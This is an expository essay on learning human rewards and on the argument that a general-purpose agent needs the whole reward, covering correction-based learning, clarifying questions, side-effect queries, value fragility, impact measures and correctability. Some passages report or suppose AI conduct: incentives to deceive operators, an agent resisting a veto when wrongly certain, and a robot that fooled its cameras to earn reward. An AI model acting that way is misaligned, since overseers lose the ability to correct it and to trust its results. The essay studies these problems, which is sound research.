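The learner must have a complete list of features from the start. Suppose the person minds boxing in a neighbour only when the neighbour is at home, but the list has no feature for whether the neighbour is home. Some corrections will then imply that boxing in is acceptable and others that it is not. No reward the learner can represent fits them all, so the limit on mistakes no longer holds. A longer list makes such gaps less likely, but the limit grows with the square of the list's length. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, describes a similar difficulty: older methods need someone to specify the features, while deep-learning methods need more data than end users can supply.

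The person also has to notice mistakes. Amin and colleagues ask the person only whether a mistake occurred, not how large the loss was, and suggest that a flaw the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for discourteous parking, but less so for damage that is hidden or appears years later. False alarms cause a different problem, because the algorithm cannot undo a cut. If the person wrongly corrected the car for driving on, the range for θ would become 0 to 1, and no later correction could bring back −0.8.

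A person usually sees only one run of a policy, and a good policy can turn out badly by chance. Amin and colleagues therefore give a version in which the person judges each action and, when one is more than ε worse than the best available, takes over from that point, since a restart might never lead back to the same situation. A single demonstration can also be affected by chance, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before each cut. The limit on mistakes then also grows with 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller raises the limit at least a hundredfold.

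Every cut relies on the person's demonstration being optimal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines people who are still learning what they like by repeatedly choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. In simulations with four imperfect ways of learning, an assistant that had the right model of the person reduced regret in every case. One that ignored this learning and assumed the person was nearly optimal could do worse than no assistant. In a later review, *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper*, the author doubts that the insight was very useful, because human learning is hard to model explicitly.

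Finally, the guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not the damage they do. A learner that will make at most 1,000 mistakes could still make an irreversible one on its first day. If the person reviews each proposed policy before the learner carries it out, a mistake wastes only the person's time, but in the version with single actions, the learner acts before the person reviews its choice. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses irreversible mistakes by giving the agent an advisor who helps it learn the reward and explore safely. Under certain assumptions about the advisor, the agent obtains most of the achievable value when it plans far enough ahead.

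### Asking in the middle of a task

An agent that can talk to the person may be able to ask before it makes a mistake. Researchers often model this as an assistance game. In such a game, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it, a user and an assistant act in a shared environment and share a reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares assistance games with systems that first learn a reward and then act on it. Its first author, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL. Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who can't be reached until she comes home from the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish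 the pie. A robot that had to finish learning before it acted would either guess the filling, with a one-in-three chance of being right, or wait for Alice before making the crust.

Planning while learning also lets the robot skip questions that are unlikely to matter. A household robot that only tried to learn Alice's whole reward might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because both answers are part of her reward. A robot that also predicts what it will be doing can put off such questions until the answers are likely to affect its actions.

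Calculating the value of information leads to the same conclusion. Suppose hiding in the wrong place would reduce Alice's reward by 1,000 and answering the question would reduce it by 0.01. If the chance of a landing is one in a million, the answer is worth at most 0.001, so the robot should not ask. If the chance rises to 1 per cent, the answer could be worth as much as 10.

A robot can safely put off a question only if the person will be able to answer it later. If aliens might land without warning, or Alice might be unreachable when they do, the robot should ask earlier. An optimal agent would account for this, but Shah says the paper describes such agents without working out how to build them.

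The robot can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl right away instead of watching a complete demonstration first and helping only the next time.

More recent work has begun to supply algorithms. AssistanceZero plans under uncertainty about the user's goal in Minecraft, and it significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish their buildings. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), study a repeated game in which the person knows something about the world that the assistant can infer only from the person's actions. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this game, and measure how far these fall short of the best joint behaviour in hindsight.

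### Permission for side effects

A cautious agent can avoid changing anything unless it knows the change is acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh study a robot that has to turn off a switch in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move boxes that might hold something fragile, or leave doors in a different position, so it treats each change as forbidden until the person allows it.

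Asking about every object would be tedious, so the robot first works out which objects could affect its plan:

1. It finds the best plan with every change allowed. The plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It forbids dirtying the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too.
3. It keeps forbidding different combinations of the relevant changes until no new ones appear.

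The search finds four relevant objects: the carpet, two boxes and a door. A third box and another door are irrelevant, because no set of answers would lead to a best plan that disturbed them. Four objects have 16 combinations of restrictions, but the robot has to plan for only five of them, because a best plan that already obeys an extra restriction remains the best when that restriction is added.

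Some of these questions matter more than others. Suppose the robot's known safe route takes 10 minutes. Crossing the carpet would take 4 minutes, opening the door and moving a box 6, and opening the door alone 8. If the robot can ask about only one object, it should ask about the carpet. In the worst case, the carpet is off limits but the door is not, and asking about the door would have saved 2 minutes. If the robot asks about the door instead, the worst case is that the door is off limits but the carpet is not, and asking about the carpet would have saved 6 minutes. Asking about the box is no better than asking about the door, because moving the box helps only if the robot may also open the door.

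Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid of 36 squares with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. The robot could ask one question, about a fixed number of carpets. The method always found the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Its advantage over a faster, greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about every relevant carpet, it didn't have to choose which ones to ask about.

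This robot learns only whether it may dirty the carpet, not how much the person dislikes a dirty one. It avoids the mistakes that repeated inverse reinforcement learning depends on, but it may have to take a slow route, and in some buildings every route has a side effect that it must ask about. For those buildings, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* minimises the expected number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

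The robot can ask only about effects it can predict. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box across it because the agent's model doesn't represent the harm, so it would have had no reason to ask about the rug.

### Language-model agents that ask for clarification

People often give language-model agents short requests that leave out something the agent needs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies such requests in software engineering, where test suites can check whether the agent succeeded. Its clarification model, CLARITI, learned to favour questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer. It scored 36.8 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, but asked about two fifths fewer questions, an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1.

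An agent can also go wrong by asking when it already has everything it needs. *CLEAT* (2026) tests a method for deciding when to ask on IN3, a collection of vague and fully specified instructions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95 per cent of all instructions. Both figures were the highest among the methods compared. The second is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first.

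But an agent with a vague instruction doesn't always need to ask about it straight away. The pie robot can make the crust before it knows the filling. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took states from the middle of real task runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the history and the available actions unchanged. In some states the context suggested how to continue, while in others the agent faced a choice that the context didn't settle. An agent that asked only when the answer mattered would tend to continue in the first group and ask in the second. The test used 150 states in each of two simulated environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and 100 in a simulated online shop, with ten responses from each model in each state.

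*LHAW* (2026) comes closer to measuring what an answer is worth. The researchers removed information from the instructions for long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, three times on each altered task. They recorded how often the agents asked and how much performance improved per question. The second measure penalises an agent that asks ten questions when only one helps.

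An agent that never asks can still succeed by luck. If it guessed Alice's filling at random in three separate runs, it would be right at least once 70 per cent of the time, but right in all three runs only 4 per cent of the time. *AM-Bench* (2026) therefore distinguishes success in at least one run from success in every run. It also compares each run on an incomplete task with runs in which the same model, using the same software, had the full instructions. This helps to separate failures caused by missing information from failures on tasks the agent couldn't have done anyway.

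Agents can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, counts this separately from asking a question and from failing to notice that anything is missing. A stated assumption is rather like a proposed policy in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, since the user has to respond only if it is wrong. This works better for a report, which the agent can rewrite, than for an irreversible action.

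These experiments mostly concern the details of a request rather than the lasting reward behind it. In LHAW, for instance, the tool answers from the original instructions, so a person has already put the missing information into words. Amin and colleagues instead assume that the person cannot communicate θ directly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out whatever seems obvious to them, so their omissions are not random. Someone who asks a robot to air the kitchen may not mention that the cat must stay indoors, and a robot that has not considered the cat will open the back door without asking.

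## The argument that a general-purpose agent needs the whole reward

The robot opens the back door because the cat's safety is part of the person's reward and the robot never learned it. A household robot might run into a few gaps like this in a year. A general-purpose agent, which takes on whatever work people give it, could run into them anywhere. That suggests an argument for giving it the entire reward before it starts:

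1. Nobody can list in advance the tasks that a general-purpose agent will face.
2. For every component of the true reward, some possible task turns on it.
3. An agent that is wrong about that component will do serious damage in such a task.
4. Nobody will be able to correct the error in time.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the people who hold one of its premises do not all hold the others. For the claim about tasks, *Bounded Alignment* (2025) holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need open-ended behaviour and lifelong learning even if its only purpose is to serve people, and that values are extremely hard to define across all possible objectives. For the claim about components, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people can communicate only some of their values, so an AI system that has learned all of those correctly still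 has to guess the rest. Amin and colleagues' theorem about every conceivable task is a stricter version of the same claim.

The claim that errors are harmful comes mainly from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. On whether people could correct the errors, Muehlhauser and Helm report that many researchers have argued that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that systems smarter than people would by default have incentives to deceive their operators.

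### What one missing value can do

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks a dislike of repetition. It might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another values the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.

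Yudkowsky claims that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would be. He doesn't set out the full argument, which he says depends on about three quarters of his earlier posts.

Whether omitting one component of value can ruin the outcome depends on how the components combine. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between making experiences pleasant and making them varied. Because it has never learned that variety matters, it puts all 10 into pleasantness. If total value is pleasantness plus variety, every split yields 10, so the omission does no harm. If the two multiply, as the components of value effectively do in Yudkowsky's examples, the best split yields 5 × 5 = 25 and the agent's split yields 10 × 0 = 0.

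When a reward is the sum of its components, an agent that leaves one out loses at most the difference between that component's highest and lowest possible values. If the component ranges from 0 to 2, the loss can't exceed 2, however hard the agent optimises the rest. *On the fragility of values* makes a similar point about adding wrong values. An agent that maximised the right values plus some unrelated ones would still produce a good world, as long as one unit of utility is small by the standard of the right values. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once they are fully spelled out, and that the fragile stage is defining them. A reply points out that an agent can also produce a lot of something without aiming to, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide.

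The amount of optimisation matters too. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. For example, someone who ignores food when picking a holiday from ten brochures will probably still eat reasonably well, because all the hotels serve meals. If they ignore food when designing a holiday from scratch, they may spend the food budget on a better view.

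### When omitted attributes compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general form of the missing food budget problem. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only J of the attributes (J < L). The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

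Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' attention and the space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the platform starts with a random ranking that scores 1 each on revenue and engagement and 7 each on diversity and well-being.

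| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes help, because the platform had too little revenue and engagement. But the robot continues past the best point, and true utility ends up lower than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little more to raise the proxy.

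Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. First, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, meaning it is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must have a low enough minimum.

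To see the first condition fail, suppose the platform can exchange well-being for revenue one for one without limit, and a unit of revenue is always worth twice as much. Giving up 100 units of well-being then gains 200 and loses 100, so a robot that knows only about revenue does nothing but good. Diminishing returns rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility that a small amount of resources would buy through it:

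sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is utility, C is resource use and sᵢ is the level of attribute i. The first condition holds if each attribute affects utility and resource use separately, its sensitivity falls towards zero as its level rises, and each extra unit of it uses at least a fixed amount of resources.

The second condition restricts the theorem more than it may seem to. On the platform, scores are squared, so negative scores also use up resources. The robot therefore has no reason to push diversity below zero, and true utility falls only to 14.1. If the proxy had mentioned three of the four attributes, true utility would have ended at 17.3, higher than at the start. Omitting an attribute is ruinous only if that attribute can become ruinously bad, as the air people breathe can and the tidiness of a desk cannot.

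The robot also has to keep optimising. If it had stopped partway, the designers would have gained 4. Yudkowsky calls this mild optimisation, and Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an agent that paints one car pink and then stops. Nobody had worked out how to specify mild optimisation so that the agent would not approve of building a second agent that tries harder.

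### Conceivable tasks and likely ones

People may know roughly which tasks an agent will get even if they can't list them, just as a taxi company can predict that most of next year's journeys will be within the city. The theorems about every conceivable task and every possible policy describe the worst case, and are proved by choosing the task or the pair of policies that exposes the error. If tasks come from ordinary use, average regret may be a better measure.

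Suppose one component of the reward matters in only one task out of 10,000, and an agent that is wrong about it loses 5 units of reward on that task. The agent's maximum regret is 5, but its average regret is 0.0005 per task. If it did 20 tasks a day, it would make the mistake about once every 16 months, and few people would answer many questions to prevent that.

But a reward may have many rare components. If 10,000 components were each independently relevant to one task in 10,000, about 63 per cent of tasks would involve at least one. The agent could safely ignore any one of them but not all. Having many users has a similar effect. If a million people each gave the agent 20 tasks a day, a mistake that each person encountered once every 16 months would happen about 2,000 times a day.

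Rare tasks can also matter on average if they could be disastrous. If one task in a million lost a billion, the average loss would be 1,000 per task, so the agent should prepare for that task even though it will probably never come up. The distinction between conceivable and likely tasks therefore answers the argument only for reward components where a mistake can do limited damage.

A learner might be able to predict some rare components from others instead of learning each one separately. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* says this would be fairly easy if human values followed from a simple principle, such as valuing everything in proportion to the pleasure or pain it brings, but argues that they don't and that most depend heavily on context. It adds that the problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. One reason could be that a more capable agent can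 bring about situations that nobody has had to judge, so records of past tasks become a worse guide to what will matter.

Some researchers avoid the problem by fixing the domain. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a list of the values that matter in a particular domain. The learner treats each value as a separate component of the reward and infers from people's behaviour what counts as promoting that value and how much weight each person gives it. But somebody has to draw up the list of values first, and for a general-purpose agent it would have the same gaps as the list of tasks.

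### Leaving everything else as it was

If an agent leaves alone everything its instructions don't mention, errors about what those things are worth do much less harm. For example, an agent that has never learned what a vase is worth can still avoid damaging it by walking around it.

The first remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was. Any gain in a correctly specified proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. But this restriction can make the robot useless. On the recommendation platform, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resources, and the other 2 are already split optimally between revenue and engagement, so the robot could not improve anything. If diversity and well-being had each started at 6, it could have raised true utility from 14 to 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that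 it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes defining low impact in general, so that a powerful AI system would not change the world extensively even if people gave it a simple or dangerous goal. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, described her measure of impact, relative reachability, on the podcast AXRP (2021). It compares the states the agent can reach after acting with those it could have reached by doing nothing. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so it receives a penalty. If it could repair the vase in ten steps, the penalty would be smaller. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state ten steps away counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, instead of 1.

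Krakovna tested the idea in small simulated worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A longer route pushes the box against a wall, where it can still move along the wall. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state doesn't help, because the robot can't return to it after either push. Relative reachability distinguishes between the two because it takes into account that the box against the wall can still move.

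In another, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. An agent that only tries to keep as many states reachable as possible would have a reason to push the sushi off the belt, because nobody can do anything else with it once it has been eaten. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that reason. "Doing nothing" is a particular action in these worlds, but Krakovna notes that it isn't well defined outside them.

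### Correcting the agent in time

The second remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to let the person change the proxy as the robot works. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off.

With no further assumptions, the best guaranteed gain is zero. The robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before the next check, so the only safe course is to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up unmentioned attributes only to raise the mentioned ones. Under this assumption, a proxy that mentions the attributes with the highest sensitivities guarantees an improvement, at least for small changes.

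On the platform, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being start with 0.07, so the person should choose revenue and engagement for the proxy. When all four attributes reach level 5, they are equally sensitive, and the person can turn the robot off with a true utility of 20, the best possible result. The same proxy did harm when nobody intervened.

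The guarantee can also stop holding too early. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 1 and well-being is at 9.8, for a total of 12.8. The first three attributes are equally sensitive, but the proxy can include only two. A robot that pursued revenue and engagement might take resources from diversity, which matters just as much, instead of from well-being.

Combining the two remedies solves this. The person chooses the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one for the other without changing the rest. Revenue and well-being would first meet at 7, and further trades would bring all four attributes to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process always converges to the best state if utility and resource use have the usual smooth, curved shapes. The robot never has more than two attributes in its objective. The person has to know how much each attribute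 currently matters, but doesn't have to describe the value of every possible state in advance.

These results depend on the assumptions that the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. Proponents of learning the whole reward argue that people cannot count on either assumption. The bound on mistakes in repeated inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since it limits the number of mistakes but not the damage from each.

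Whether an agent has a reason to resist correction depends on how sure it is of its reward. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to a person, and the person knows which. Going ahead without asking is worth 0 on average. Letting the person stop the plan is worth 5 on average, because the person would block it if it was bad. If the agent is instead certain the plan is worth 10, it expects that a veto could only reduce that value. The agent might be wrongly certain because it never considered something the person cares about, such as a cat.

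Deference of this kind would have to work from the start and keep working as the agent became more capable. Taylor et al. (2016) consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover. An off switch that works only because the agent hasn't found out about it would fail that test.

People also have to recognise mistakes before they can correct them. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) suggest training a model to split tasks that are too complex for people to judge into parts that people can still guide. This relies on the hypothesis that the complete solution will be aligned if the solutions to the parts are. They present the proposal as a roadmap and call for experiments to measure how far the hypothesis holds. It could fail if harmless parts caused harm when combined, as when two cleaning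 products that are safe separately produce a poisonous gas when mixed.

Mai and colleagues also point out that human values change. Even a learner that identified the whole reward today would need corrections later. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as an iterative process in which no single mechanism is likely to be enough and systems will probably need regular monitoring throughout their lifetime. Learning the whole reward would therefore not remove the need for correction, though a learner that knew more of it would need correcting less often.

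### Narrow learning and limited tasks

Two proposals are meant to make agents very useful while reducing what they have to know. Christiano defends one of them, narrow value learning, in which the system learns a person's immediate goals instead of their preferences about the distant future.

On Arbital, Christiano explains why the ambitious alternative is so hard. It needs answers to questions on which people are uncertain and inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, or which kinds of creature matter. He doubts that a single notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases. He then gives three reasons to think that narrow learning could go a long way:

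- Some immediate goals are useful for almost anything else a person might want. Examples are staying in control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding one's own wishes better. An agent could pursue these with all its ingenuity and leave it to people to decide later what the resources are for.
- An agent could help people to think without knowing what they will conclude. It would need to recognise errors in reasoning, which go against a person's short-term aims, and not their deepest values.
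- With help from AI assistants, people could form and carry out sophisticated long-term plans themselves, so an agent that assisted only with the next step might be enough.

The first of these greatly reduces the relevant part of the reward, because people want to stay in control whether their tastes are ordinary or unusual. But the agent has to understand "control" well enough to rule out empty versions of it, such as a person approving every decision without understanding any.

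Yudkowsky proposes limiting the task instead. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an agent that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. He contrasts this with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. The task-directed agent can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its users would have to explain, for example, how to cure cancer without killing patients, but not everything that makes a future good. He expects this to reduce the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also warns that the power to give such orders would be a continuing temptation to the people who had it.

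A limited task might also need only limited abilities. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes the safety principle as not running a dangerous search, rather than making sure it returns the right answer. One obstacle is that more power and resources help with almost any task, so designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire them in many places. Another is that an agent can often work out how to do something specific from its more general abilities.

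His test case is an agent that people can safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. It must not run over anyone standing between it and a car, or choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper. If someone presses the abort button while the agent is building machines to do the painting, the machines have to stop too. None of these requirements is in the order, so the agent has to get them from somewhere else.

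### How much of the reward a restriction needs

Both proposals rely on restrictions such as "avoid unnecessary side effects" or "stay within the task". The main objection is that an agent must already know much of the reward it was supposed not to need before it can apply these restrictions.

Yudkowsky himself gives some of the best examples in *low impact*. Suppose an agent has to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. The cure would lower the death rate, so the agent could reduce its impact by killing as many people as it saved. To prevent this, designers could exempt the consequences of completing the task from the impact penalty. But if the agent paints cars pink with tiny machines that copy themselves, the spread of those machines is also a consequence of painting the cars. The rule has to let people notice that their cars are pink but stop the machines from consuming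 the countryside. The obvious difference is that the first effect is acceptable and the second is bad, and a rule that relies on this difference is no simpler than "avoid bad effects".

Even counting changes requires choosing what to count. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan observes that a butterfly's wings may change all of the weather a year later, which shouldn't count as a side effect, while deliberately sending a hurricane to a city should. A measure based on the movement of air could treat the two alike.

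Krakovna thinks an impact measure probably cannot be useful without including some human preferences. In an example she cites from Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the bucket might contain special water that someone needs. She adds that designers can put preferences into the measure through the features it uses or the weight it gives each option. She is unsure whether this is easier than learning values in general, but it would at least give the reward function a separate part that people could inspect.

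The rejoinder is right that restrictions depend on the reward, but they differ in how much of it they need.

| Rule | What the agent must know about the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing without permission | Which changes the person has allowed | Almost every plan needs permission |
| Avoid large changes | Which quantities to count | Blocks large good changes and allows small bad ones |
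| Avoid changes that people would object to | What people would object to | Fails wherever the predictions fail |

None of the three requires the agent to know how good or bad each change is. The robot that asked whether it might cross the carpet never found out how much the person disliked dirty carpets. An agent that needed only a yes or no for each change could ignore most of the true reward, as long as it recognised the changes and could be cautious about the rest without serious loss.

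In an exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about which rule to aim for. Yudkowsky argues that it is probably much easier to specify an agent that avoids needless effects and tells the user about large ones than an agent that predicts harm so reliably that nobody needs to check. Christiano doubts that an agent can follow any instruction such as "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. He also thinks most errors in such predictions would be mild, because an agent doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user would object to being killed.

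Yudkowsky replies that the danger comes from optimisation, which may find a plan that kills the user but that the user would approve by mistake. A comment on Arbital relays a small example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot held the block some distance from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it was inside. Unlike the user in Yudkowsky's case, the team could see the mistake, and they apparently fixed it by adding the position of the robot's joints to its inputs.

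A reply to *Low impact* describes how an agent might handle poor predictions. The agent would leave a variable alone if it predicted that a person would call the change problematic. If it predicted badly, it would have to be cautious about the many changes it thought a person might object to. This protects people only if the agent knows when it is unsure, because an agent that confidently predicted that nobody would mind an open door would not be cautious about it.

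Language models have changed this dispute, because they can already answer many questions about what people would object to. *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether this removes a difficulty that alignment researchers used to emphasise. Its author recalls that researchers at MIRI treated specifying human values as a major problem. The opposing view is that understanding was never the hard part, since GPT-4 can understand human values without caring about them. If so, the knowledge that a restriction requires may be fairly easy to obtain, and the harder problem is getting the agent to act on it, which would remain a problem even if the agent knew the whole reward.

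Yudkowsky also suggests a less demanding fallback, in which the agent would list the effects it expects from a plan in order of size and ask its operators about the largest. The agent would need a measure of size but would not have to judge which effects were good, and it would report the self-copying paint before using it. In the kitchen example, though, the open back door would be near the bottom of the list, so the person would still have to think of the cat.
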